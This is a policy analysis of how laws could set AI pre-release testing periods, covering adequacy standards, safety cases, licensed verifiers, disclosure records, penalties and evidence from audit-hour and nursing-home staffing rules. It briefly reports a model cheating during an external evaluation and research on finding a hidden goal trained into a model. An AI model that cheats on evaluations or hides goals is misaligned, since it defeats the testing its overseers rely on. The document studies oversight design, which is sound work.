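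On balance, the experiments favour an adequacy standard for launch decisions, because test results for AI models are often ambiguous and a company racing a rival to market has short-term incentives. I wouldn't call this evidence strong on its own, since the experiments record single decisions about imaginary companies.

 They also involve people who expect an auditor to check their work, and most AI developers have nothing comparable yet.

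### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A developer needs a way to show that its testing was adequate. The leading candidate is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

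For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't materially help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer could support that in two ways:

- The model lacks the necessary knowledge. The developer would show low scores on tests of laboratory know-how, and evidence that testers had tried hard to draw out the model's full ability.
- The model has the knowledge, but its safeguards keep it from amateurs. The developer would show that skilled attackers had failed to get past them, and that it could spot and stop anyone who did.

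How much testing time is needed depends on the argument that the model is safe. Twelve days may be plenty if the model scores far below the danger level even after fine-tuning. But if the argument rests entirely on safeguards, 20 days without a successful attack may prove little, because the public will have years to try.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was about a year old. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. An AI developer that has already announced a launch date may likewise start by assuming that its system is safe.

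### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would leave the judgment of adequacy to private companies called independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license. Only "very large" developers would have to hire one, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

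Under the bill, an annual auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, and a verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's handling of the risks it found were adequate. If the framework promised three days of testing, the developer could pass the audit by testing for three days, but the verifier could still find three days inadequate.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods and its staff's qualifications. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The report would also have to describe any limits on access. The developer would have 14 days to respond to the recommendations, and the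 verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the response.

These provisions don't require a developer to wait for a favourable report before releasing a model. A developer on a 73-day cycle would release about two models between six-monthly reports. The verifier would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that a changed model had undermined its earlier conclusions, but by then the model might be on sale. The developer could be fined for failing to answer a recommendation, but the bill has no express fine for answering and then declining to follow it. The Commerce Department could, however, write rules that require corrections, and could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

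The definition of adequacy is also loose. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion of benefits and estimates a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A developer could meet this standard by raising its forecast of the benefits, without doing any more testing.

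OpenAI supports the approach. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's third-party reviews.

### Whether automated tests do more in less time

Developers also argue against fixed periods on the grounds that much of the testing is now automated. OpenAI made this argument in 2025 in response to complaints about its short testing times.

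Part of the claim is clearly right. A team can run thousands of automated test questions on a model overnight and repeat them on every checkpoint. AI agents can also do some of the investigating. In July 2025 Anthropic described an agent that searched for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The agent succeeded in about 13% of attempts on its own and 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, so more computing power partly replaced more time.

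But in the same experiment, the combined system still missed the goal more than half the time. Faster tests also would not have resolved METR's doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol, because those doubts came from the model's cheating.

How much time automation saves depends on which part of the work it speeds up. In the earlier 20-day example, running the tests took five days and everything else took 15. If automation cuts the running time to one day, the total falls only to 16 days. If agents also halve the time for everything else, it falls to 8.5 days. So a developer that wants credit for automation should have to show that its agents design tests and interpret results well, not just that they run tests quickly. Agents are improving fast, so evidence from 2025 may already understate what they can do. That is a reason to let developers present new evidence, which a fixed number of days or hours doesn't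 allow.

### Who decides what is adequate

Critics of adequacy standards worry that "adequate" will come to mean whatever the developer already planned to do. The developer knows the most about the model, writes the safety case and chooses the tests. A regulator who disagrees has to explain why another week of testing would have mattered, usually without knowing what it would have revealed.

Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps. The rules could also require it to file a test plan before testing begins, stating which results would make it delay the launch. That would keep it from dismissing a test as unimportant after a bad result.

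Independent verifiers would have a reason to be lenient, because the developer would choose and pay them. With only about five customers in the market, losing one would cut a verifier's possible business by about a fifth, and a strict verifier might lose several. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a second assessment to check a verifier's findings. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the fault and recommended an adequate correction. The threat of revocation should discourage leniency, but the exception may encourage verifiers to protect themselves with long lists of recommendations.

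The bill weakens these incentives by shielding verifiers from lawsuits. A victim of a catastrophe could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was merely careless would not be liable. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the bill gives verifiers close to complete protection.

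A regulator could also assign verifiers itself, so that they wouldn't lose customers for being strict. Khan, writing about OpenAI's similar blueprint, suggests that because there are so few developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The government would need enough staff to keep up with every release.

The hardest objection to judging adequacy is that the science may be too weak to support a judgment. If METR could not produce a firm estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol with nearly everything it asked for, a verifier may have no sound basis for calling that model's testing adequate or inadequate. The same problem applies equally to a fixed minimum, since nobody can show that 20 days is right either. But a fixed minimum still guarantees some time for testing when experts disagree, which a judgment of adequacy may not.

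### A number that the developer may rebut

The law can combine the two approaches by using the minimum number of days as a presumption. Testing that lasted fewer than 20 qualifying days would count as inadequate unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer with good automated tests could try to show that 12 days were enough, while one without such evidence would test for the full 20.

FIN 46 dealt with the 3% convention in a similar way. It presumed that outside equity below 10% of an entity's assets was too little, but let a company prove that its entity needed less. Equity above 10% wasn't automatically enough, either. A testing law should copy that second feature, because if 20 days always sufficed, developers would stop there. The regulator should be able to show that a particular model needs longer.

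A developer could rebut the presumption with a blind trial. An outside evaluator would plant known faults, such as a hidden dangerous skill, in 40 copies of an older model. If the developer's 12-day process found the faults in 34 copies and a conventional 20-day process found them in 30, that would be good evidence that the shorter process was no worse. It would be weaker evidence about new kinds of fault, because the evaluator can only plant faults that somebody has thought of.

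The presumption also keeps costs down. Using the invented figures from earlier, judging all 25 releases a year would cost $15 million. If developers accepted the number for 20 of them and contested it for five, the cost would be:

20 × $0.1 million + 5 × $0.6 million = $5 million

The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator can't decide in time. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a late government evaluation would let the developer release its model, whereas under a presumption the developer would keep testing until day 20. If the regulator were overloaded, a developer with a good case for stopping at day 12 would have to test for at most eight more days, and one with a bad case would gain nothing from the delay.

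## The case for records, disclosure and inspection

A presumption of 20 days works only if someone outside the company can count the days. The other remedies have the same weakness. A careful definition of "release version" doesn't help if the regulator can't find out which version the testers had, and officials can't apply a general anti-avoidance rule to an arrangement they don't know about.

Even simple facts, such as how long testing lasted, are hard to establish from what companies now publish. OpenAI's figure of 15 days for METR's tests of o3 matches the three weeks given elsewhere if OpenAI meant working days, but readers can't check whether it did. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max avoids this ambiguity because it gives dates.

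Tax officials had a similar problem in the 1990s. A company's return showed a large deduction but not the scheme that produced it. The United States and Britain responded by making companies and their advisers report certain schemes.

### How tax authorities made schemes visible

Since the early 2000s, an American company that takes part in a "reportable transaction" has had to describe it on a separate form and send a copy to a specialist office of the IRS. Some transactions qualify because the IRS has named the scheme. Others qualify because of outward signs, such as a very large loss, an adviser who makes clients promise secrecy, or a fee that the adviser will refund if the tax benefit fails. An official can spot these signs without understanding the scheme. Advisers must also report these transactions and keep lists of their clients. If the IRS asks for a list, the adviser has 20 business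 days to produce it and owes $10,000 for each day after that.

Britain's version, Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS), began in 2004. Anyone who designs or sells a scheme (a "promoter") must normally explain it to HMRC within five business days of first offering it. HMRC gives the scheme a number, which clients put on their tax returns. Officials can therefore learn of a scheme before the first returns arrive and later find the people who used it.

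The IRS also asks larger companies which of their own tax positions they doubt. Since 2010, these companies have filed a schedule of uncertain tax positions, listing those for which they have set money aside in their accounts in case the IRS disagrees. They rank the positions by size but don't give the amounts.

There is good evidence that disclosure helps officials find people who use loopholes. In 2000 the IRS identified a tax shelter known as Son of BOSS, which created artificial losses for wealthy individuals, and then fought promoters in court for their client lists. By March 2005 more than 1,100 people had joined a settlement, and the IRS had collected $3.2 billion.

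The evidence that disclosure deters people is weaker. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2012 that promoters had disclosed more than 2,000 tax avoidance schemes since 2004 and that this had helped the government close loopholes. But promoters were still disclosing over 100 new schemes a year, and HMRC had 41,000 open cases involving individuals and small businesses. A client could disclose a scheme, keep the disputed tax for years and hope to win. In 2014 Parliament let HMRC demand that tax up front from users of disclosed schemes, which took away the benefit of delay. A testing regulator would need a similar power, because a developer that discloses a doubtful schedule and launches anyway has already gained the time.

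### Too many reports, and too few

An early version of the American tax disclosure rules made companies report any transaction whose tax and accounting treatment differed by more than $10 million. That covered a great deal of ordinary business, and the IRS dropped the category in 2006. The law professor Joshua Blank argued in 2009 that heavy penalties for failing to report had made the problem worse, because cautious taxpayers reported harmless transactions and aggressive taxpayers could hide among them. A frontier developer could likewise overwhelm a regulator by filing a record of every checkpoint it saved, so it should have to file records only for the checkpoints that evaluators test or customers use.

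The schedule of uncertain positions had a different fault. In a 2017 study, the accounting researcher Erin Towery found that companies set aside less money for uncertain tax benefits after the schedule took effect, but didn't claim fewer benefits. They seem to have changed their accounts to avoid having to list anything. If a testing law made developers report only updates they privately suspected were new models, managers would learn not to write their suspicions down. It would be safer to base the reporting requirement on a fact, such as a changed checkpoint or a higher benchmark score.

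American courts have also struck down parts of the system. In 2022 the Sixth Circuit set aside a 2007 notice in which the IRS named a scheme, because the agency hadn't first asked for public comment. The Tax Court reached the same result that year on a notice about land-conservation deductions. An AI regulator that wanted to name a new avoidance method within weeks would need a statute that expressly let it act first and take comments afterwards.

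### When the adviser can afford the penalty

In 1998 a partner at the accounting firm KPMG wrote a memo about whether to register a tax shelter with the IRS. He calculated that an average deal would earn the firm $360,000 in fees and expose it to a penalty of at most $31,000 for failing to register. He recommended not registering, and KPMG followed his advice. A Senate committee published the memo in 2003. Two years later KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over its shelters and agreed to pay $456 million.

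Congress had by then changed the penalties. Since 2004, an adviser that fails to report a tax scheme the IRS has named has owed the greater of $200,000 or half of its fees, with the share rising to three-quarters if the failure was deliberate. Since 2017, Britain has charged anyone who enables an abusive tax scheme that is later defeated a penalty equal to their fee.

There are too few frontier developers to support a market in ready-made avoidance schemes. The closest equivalent to a promoter of such schemes would be an evaluator that sold empty assurances, such as a statement that staffing was adequate when there were no testers. Such an evaluator should lose its fee and its accreditation.

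### Five records for a testing period

Most of what a regulator needs to see already exists inside the company or the evaluator, because computers log it automatically.

| Record | Conduct it would expose |
|---|---|
| Dated fingerprint of each tested or released checkpoint | Counting days spent on an early version |
| Logs of access and computing power | An eight-day wait for a login, or half the promised chips |
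| Hours by person, task and model | Waiting recorded as testing, or the same 20 names on three lists |
| External evaluator's statement | Conditions that stopped useful work |
| Protected reports from employees | Falsified versions of the other four |

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing one parameter produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the parameters. On the day testers received a checkpoint, the developer could send the regulator its fingerprint without revealing anything about the model. The developer couldn't later substitute another version or change the date.

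In the earlier 20-day example, testers got the finished model only on day 19. Suppose the developer filed fingerprints on days 1, 10, 16 and 19. At launch on day 21, only the fourth fingerprint would match the released model, and an official with no technical training could count the two days between that filing and the launch.

A fingerprint shows that a model changed but not by how much, since a trivial edit and a month of reinforcement learning both produce a new string. It covers only the files the developer puts into the calculation, so filters and system prompts need fingerprints too. It also doesn't prove that the company's servers were running the fingerprinted checkpoint when a tester asked a question. Server logs should therefore link each batch of requests to a fingerprint, and testers can repeat a fixed set of questions to see whether the answers change.

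Time records are the easiest of the five to fake, but regulators can compare them with other evidence, as US officials do with nursing homes' payroll records. If a timesheet shows 60 hours of model testing in a week when the access log shows no requests, whoever submitted it has to explain the difference.

The evaluator's statement should be a factual form that records which checkpoints the evaluator had and when, its usage limits, and which planned tests it couldn't run. An evaluator that would hesitate to call the access a customer gave it inadequate may still be willing to write "login received on day 8".

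### What the European Code already asks for

The European Commission's Code of Practice provides for some of this disclosure. Under Measure 7.3, signatories tell the AI Office how they ran and scored each evaluation and how results compare across versions of the model. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. The office could learn from these samples, for instance, that a model scored badly because it refused to answer.

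Signatories must also describe the access and resources they gave to internal and external testers. External evaluators can send their part of this description directly to the AI Office, so the developer need not see it first. Measure 7.4 also requires signatories to provide any available reports by external evaluators, within confidentiality limits, and to explain why they chose those evaluators. A signatory that used no external evaluators must explain why an exemption applied.

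But the two measures don't expressly require dates of access, checkpoint identifiers or the hours spent on each task. A signatory could write that evaluators "had three weeks of access to pre-release checkpoints". The developer in the 20-day example could truthfully write this if the evaluators got their first checkpoint three weeks before launch. The AI Office could ask for more, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

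The timing is also a problem. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. But if the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later and send a shorter one in the meantime. The shorter report doesn't have to include the Measure 7.3 details, so the office might not learn how little access testers had until three weeks after the launch.

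Adding the missing records would be a modest change. Signatories must already keep a secure register of every device and location that stores a model's unreleased parameters, and keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years. They would need to add a fingerprint and a date to the register, and share the relevant entries before launch.

### Trusting and verifying in California

California's SB 53 relies more on what companies choose to write about their safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise. The law therefore leaves them to design these practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report describes this approach as a way to learn enough about AI risks to write better laws later.

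Verification is still weak under SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report accepts that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Both are right about SB 53 as it stands, because the law requires a company to keep its own promises but no official routinely checks whether it has.

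*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. These aren't law yet, but California has passed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. A registry doesn't give auditors the right to see a checkpoint log, so a testing mandate would have to grant that right.

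### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can establish depends on which records it sees. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels and give very uncertain estimates of their cost:

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several checkpoints through an interface; the company's written statements | Any deliberate concealment |
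| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, computing records, staff interviews | Long-running concealment; problems outside the samples |
| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | Full logs, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the system's designers |

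A Level 1 auditor might test the early checkpoint for 18 days and take the company's word that it closely resembled the final one. A Level 2 auditor would confirm that the model it examined was the one in use, and rerun a sample of the company's own tests. Those checks should expose the 20-day scheme. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought Level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, but that Level 3 would not be ready before 2027.

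A Level 2 audit takes longer than the 73 days between some releases, so it can't come before every launch. Instead, an auditor could examine the developer's logging system once a year, and the regulator could check the records it produces for each model. Each check might take a day.

Two of the paper's other proposals would suit a testing period well. A certificate would lapse when a material change undermined its assumptions, so an old approval wouldn't automatically cover a new checkpoint. And if a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw the unfavourable conclusion. Under the second rule, a day with no log wouldn't count toward the 20 days, so the developer would gain nothing by losing the log.

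### When avoidance pays

Records raise the chance of getting caught, but the consequences also have to matter. For a company that cares only about money, avoidance pays when

value of a day × days saved > chance of a sanction × size of the sanction

Suppose launching a day earlier is worth $5 million, half the value assumed in the earlier examples. Saving 20 business days is then worth $100 million. A $1 million fine can't deter a violation that saves that much time, even if detection is certain. If the chance of a sanction is 25%, the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter it.

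None of the laws discussed here sets a minimum testing period, so none fines a developer for missing one. But the maximum fines in existing AI laws show what legislators have been willing to impose. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European maximum is 3% of global turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

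| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of the $100 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 1% |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 1% |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 3% |
| EU, company with $3 billion turnover | $90 million | 90% |
| EU, company with $20 billion turnover | $600 million | 600% |

A developer that avoided the minimum testing period on five releases in a year would gain $500 million and owe New York at most $13 million. In Europe, the company with $20 billion of turnover would break even if it had a 17% chance of receiving the maximum fine, but regulators rarely start with the maximum. The smaller company could pay the full fine every time and still come out $10 million ahead.

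These calculations leave out reputation, lawsuits and the managers' own wish to avoid a disaster, all of which can matter more than a fine. They also rest on the assumption that the company doesn't care about the law, though many companies do. A small fine can still deter carelessness, such as a late filing.

### Restarting the testing period

A regulator could instead make the developer start again if it finds before launch that the 20 days didn't qualify. That would eliminate the $100 million gain.

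On its own, though, a restart doesn't penalize the attempt. Suppose the developer would have launched on day 41 if it had followed the rule, and tries to launch on day 21. If officials catch the attempt, the developer tests for another 20 days and launches on day 41 anyway. If they don't, it gains 20 days. Trying to launch early therefore benefits the developer on average whenever the chance of detection is below 100%.

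The law therefore needs to add days for serious violations. If every day is worth the same, the number that makes the gamble break even is

extra days = days saved × (1 − chance of detection) ÷ chance of detection

| Chance of detection before launch | Extra days after the restart |
|---|---|
| 25% | 60 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 5 |

A regulator that penalizes an early launch with a delay doesn't need to know how much each day is worth to the developer, because a delay automatically costs more when time is worth more. To set a fine, the regulator has to guess whether launching early is worth $5 million a day or $50 million.

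The table also shows why records matter so much to this remedy. At a 25% chance of detection, the developer would face 60 extra days, which is most of the interval between two models, and a court might well find that excessive. If fingerprints and access logs raise the chance to 80%, five extra days would be enough. Extra days should apply only when a developer files false records or conceals something. A developer that tests for one day too few because it misread a public holiday should only have to make up that day.

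Restarting the testing period after launch means withdrawing the model. The AI Office has the power to order this, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Withdrawal could cost the developer far more than $5 million a day, but it would also disrupt customers who had done nothing wrong. If a model shows no sign of danger, the regulator could leave it on sale while evaluators test it, and add those days to the testing period before the developer's next launch.

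### False records and trade secrets

A developer willing to cheat on testing may also falsify the logs. Filing them daily makes this harder, because the developer would have to invent a consistent story before knowing what officials would ask. Copies held by the evaluator help for the same reason. But if the developer secretly served testers a weaker model under the right fingerprint, neither precaution would necessarily reveal it, and only an insider might know.

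Insiders need a way to report problems. According to 高, the AI Office now has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. In large tax cases, the IRS pays informants 15% to 30% of what it collects. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties at the highest assurance levels. A regulator whose main remedy is extra testing days collects no money, so legislators would have to fund the rewards separately.

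Developers will object that logs reveal trade secrets, and some logs do. A competitor might learn from computing records how large the next model is. But developers can also use secrecy to hide a missing test. Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer decide what to redact from its own report, under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposes that the developer file a complete version with the regulator in confidence and that someone else settle disputed redactions. Under the EU Code, the AI Office already receives an unredacted report, except where national security law forbids it. Developers should file testing logs the same way and publish the dates, the length of access and the evaluator's name.

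### Evaluators and regulators with little power

Outside evaluators can report only on what developers let them see, and they depend on developers for access to the next model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the company itself or by vendors it selected. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. That would help with money, but evaluators would still need developers' permission to test their models, so the law also has to give accredited evaluators a right of access.

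Brundage and colleagues explain that auditors in other industries often see a threat to their independence when one client supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator that worked only for the few frontier developers would exceed that threshold, so it would need other customers or public funding.

The regulators are small too. Stan reports that the European unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 people. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. AI Founders, in the Czech commentary *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), expects enforcement to follow complaints rather than systematic checks, and reports that eight think tanks want 160 staff by 2030. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the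 Act, has complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

The United States has less capacity and no compulsory testing to enforce. CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and now reports informally to a White House office. Level 1 audits of 25 releases a year would cost $7.5 million to $15 million, which could use up the center's whole budget.

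Automatic records would let a small regulator do more. Software could compare fingerprints and dates for all 25 releases, and officials could give each release a one-in-five chance of a full inspection before launch, or about five inspections a year. A developer that cheated on five releases in a way the software missed would face this chance of at least one inspection:

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If an inspection uncovered one false log, officials could then go back through the other four.

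## What minimum hours and staffing achieved in auditing and nursing homes

Catching a developer with a false log of testing hours protects the public only if the missing hours would have improved the testing. Supporters and critics of minimums disagree about whether they would, and about whether companies respond to a minimum by doing more work or by finding a way around it. No AI developer has had to meet a minimum yet, so the closest evidence comes from auditing in South Korea and nursing homes in the United States, where regulators have collected data on working hours for years.

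### How South Korea sets audit hours

Companies usually choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts for errors and fraud, much as AI developers choose their evaluators. After a large accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering in 2015, South Korea rewrote its audit law. In *Revision to the Act on External Audit of Stock Companies* (2017), the regulator, the Financial Services Commission, compared the reform to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed after Enron collapsed. The reform set a standard number of hours for each audit from the 2019 business year.

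The Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the auditors' professional body, calculates the number by sorting companies into 11 groups, using factors such as size and stock-market listing, and giving each company a basic figure based on its size and industry. According to Asia Economy's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*, the institute then adjusts that figure for the company's subsidiaries, risky accounts, recent losses and other features.

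Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, explain that a cap limited sudden increases in hours. For example, if the formula gave 1,600 hours for a mid-sized company whose last audit took 1,000, the standard was 1,300 because the increase in the first year could not exceed 30%. Most companies below the largest size also had to meet only a percentage of their standard at first, and the smallest were exempt.

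If an audit's hours fall well short of the standard, the regulator may choose the company's next auditor. Companies complained that this turned a rough guide into a minimum. The Korean Accounting Association, which studied the reform for the regulator, agreed that the rules should clearly describe the hours as a guideline. 최, 조 and colleagues (2026), in *표준감사시간 산출모형의 적정성 검토*, calculated the standard for individual companies and found that actual hours generally exceeded it at listed companies but still fell short at unlisted ones.

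### Longer audits, with uncertain gains in quality

Average audit hours rose 38% after the reform, from 1,553 in 2017 to 2,149 in 2021, according to the association's study, as reported in Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*. Fees rose 84%, partly because auditors also charged more per hour.

It is much harder to tell whether the longer audits were better, because nobody can directly observe the errors that auditors missed. Most researchers look at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment, such as an estimate of how many customers won't pay their bills. A statistical model predicts a company's normal accruals from its sales and equipment. Researchers treat a large gap between predicted and actual accruals as a sign that managers may have adjusted the profit and the auditor let them.

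Kim and Jeong compared listed Korean companies in 2018 and 2019, using 3,928 company-years. The gap averaged 7.7% of a company's assets. After controlling for size, debt and other differences, they found that it was 1.1 percentage points smaller in 2019, about a seventh of the average. But they had no comparison group outside the reform, so anything else that changed in 2019 could have caused the fall. For example, the largest companies also had to have their internal financial controls audited for the first time that year.

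The two researchers then found that quality improved more at companies where hours rose more. But they had first removed the 984 companies whose quality, by their own measure, had fallen, slightly more than the 952 they kept. Their result therefore can't show whether extra hours helped a typical company.

박 (2022), in *표준감사시간제도 도입이 잠정이익 수정에 미치는 영향*, used a more direct measure based on how often, and by how much, companies revised the provisional profits they had announced before the audit finished. Both increased significantly after 2019. That suggests auditors were catching more errors, although companies may also have announced less accurate figures.

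Companies also corrected their past accounts more often after the reform. *Regulatory reinforcement, audit effort, and market perceptions of restatements* (Yoon and Chung, 2025) studied 12,970 company-years from 2016 to 2022. In their model, longer audit hours account for 44% of the increase. The model can't separate the effect of the hours rule from that of the rest of the reform, which included tougher penalties for fraud and gave companies their own reasons to correct old mistakes.

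The association reached no clear conclusion about audit quality. Companies with longer audits tended to have smaller discretionary accruals, and this link strengthened after 2019. Longer audits also tended to produce more corrections to a company's draft accounts, but that link weakened. A modest improvement is plausible, but the Korean studies can't establish how much of it came from the hours rule.

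A standard can also lead auditors who used to do more to cut back toward it. From 2011 to 2014, the institute published average audit hours by industry and company size, with no penalty for falling short. Kim and Jeong cite a 2017 study by Shin and Jeong, who found that audits above the published average became shorter every year. Part of that decline may have happened anyway, since an unusually long audit is often followed by a more ordinary one. But it is consistent with the worry that developers would schedule 20 days of testing for a model that needs 60.

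The standard also hasn't stopped auditors from competing on price. Asia Economy's *Falling Audit Fees for Listed Companies... FSS Vows Zero Tolerance* reported in June 2026 that average fees for listed companies had fallen from 265 million won in 2023 to 252 million in 2025, and that hours were falling too. The financial supervisor threatened to inspect auditors who cut their hours too far without good reason.

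### Auditors who misreport their time

Research on audit hours depends on time records, which are often unreliable. Ji reports in *Haphazard Audit Hours... Quality Control Remains a 'Challenge'* that in 2021 Korean officials criticised how all 13 firms in one published round of inspections managed audit hours. At one firm, Induk, staff had entered and approved some hours before the auditors took part in the work, and a director had approved unreasonable hours without checking them. A staffing floor for AI testing could produce similar nominal hours.

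Earlier research mostly concerns the opposite problem, in which auditors record fewer hours than they worked. An auditor who spends 120 hours on a task budgeted at 100 may record only 100 to avoid looking slow. In *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, Bernardi and Arnold gave a written scenario to 152 audit managers and 342 senior auditors, and concluded from their answers that underreporting may occur in more than 67% of cases where work runs over budget. Because the scenario was hypothetical, this figure isn't a measured rate.

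Auditors can also mark a step as complete without finishing it. *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* describes a survey of staff at the eight largest accounting firms at the time. Of 409 respondents, 85% said they did this rarely or never. Those who did it usually said that the step seemed unnecessary or that they were short of time. The practice was probably more common than these answers suggest, because people tend to understate their own misconduct.

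Research on tight budgets in auditing shows that professionals with a reputation to protect will change their time records when it suits them or their firm. *Good hours, bad hours and auditors' defence mechanisms in audit firms* identifies six ways of doing this, based on interviews with partners and senior staff at the four largest firms. The research doesn't show how often a staffing minimum would lead testers to invent hours, because a tight budget gives people a reason to record too few hours rather than too many.

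### Payroll records in nursing homes

American regulators measure nursing-home staffing in hours per resident per day. If a home has 100 residents and its nurses and aides work 350 hours in a day, it provides 3.5 hours per resident.

For years, public ratings of nursing homes relied on staffing hours that the homes reported themselves for the two weeks before their annual inspection. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has collected daily hours from payroll data since 2016 and used them in its ratings since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Kaiser Health News, a non-profit news service, compared the two sets of figures in 2018 and found lower staffing in the payroll data for seven homes in ten. The average decrease was 12%.

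*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) used a year of payroll data from more than 15,000 homes. CMS calculates an expected staffing level for each home from its residents' needs. *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (Lagasse) reports that more than half of the homes reached that level on less than a fifth of days. Staffing was also low at weekends, and it rose before and during annual inspections and fell again afterwards, so the old two-week reports had covered some of the best-staffed days of the year.

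The study describes staffing but doesn't measure what happened to residents. The expected level was a benchmark for ratings, so a home that missed it had not necessarily broken a rule. Skilled Nursing News' *Why Staffing Ratios May Not Be the Best Way to Measure* (2022) reports that, in another study by Dana Mukamel and colleagues, homes with larger daily swings in staffing scored worse on some quality measures, a difference that average staffing didn't fully capture. Badly managed homes may have both unstable staffing and poor care, so the swings aren't necessarily the cause. Still, the finding is a reason to check AI testing day by day as well as on average.

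In 2018 CMS began giving its lowest staffing rating to nursing homes that reported seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that 27% fewer homes then reported days with no registered nurse, but 7% more reported days when a nurse was present for less than the required eight hours. The inspector general saw an overall improvement, and an hour with a nurse is better for residents than none. But some homes seem to have done just enough to avoid the penalty. The comparison has no control group of homes exempt from the policy, so other changes in 2018 may have contributed.

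### State minimums and cheaper staff

Several American states have raised their minimum nursing hours, which gives researchers a better test than a single national reform would. Chen and Grabowski (2015) followed nursing homes in California and Ohio through such increases. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5% on average, inspectors cited homes for fewer severe failings, and some health problems that need intensive nursing became less common.

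Homes also met the requirement in the cheapest way. Every hour of direct care counted equally toward the minimums, so homes mostly added aides, and the share of care from qualified nurses fell. They also cut support staff, whose hours didn't count. The study's main weaknesses are that it covers two states and relies on staffing figures that homes reported themselves, before the payroll system began.

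Matsudaira (2014) studied California alone and reached a less favourable result. He compared homes that had to hire many more staff to reach the new minimum with homes that already met it. The homes that had been short of staff added many hours, mainly from aides, but he found no improvement in measured care. His result depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed in similar ways without the new minimum.

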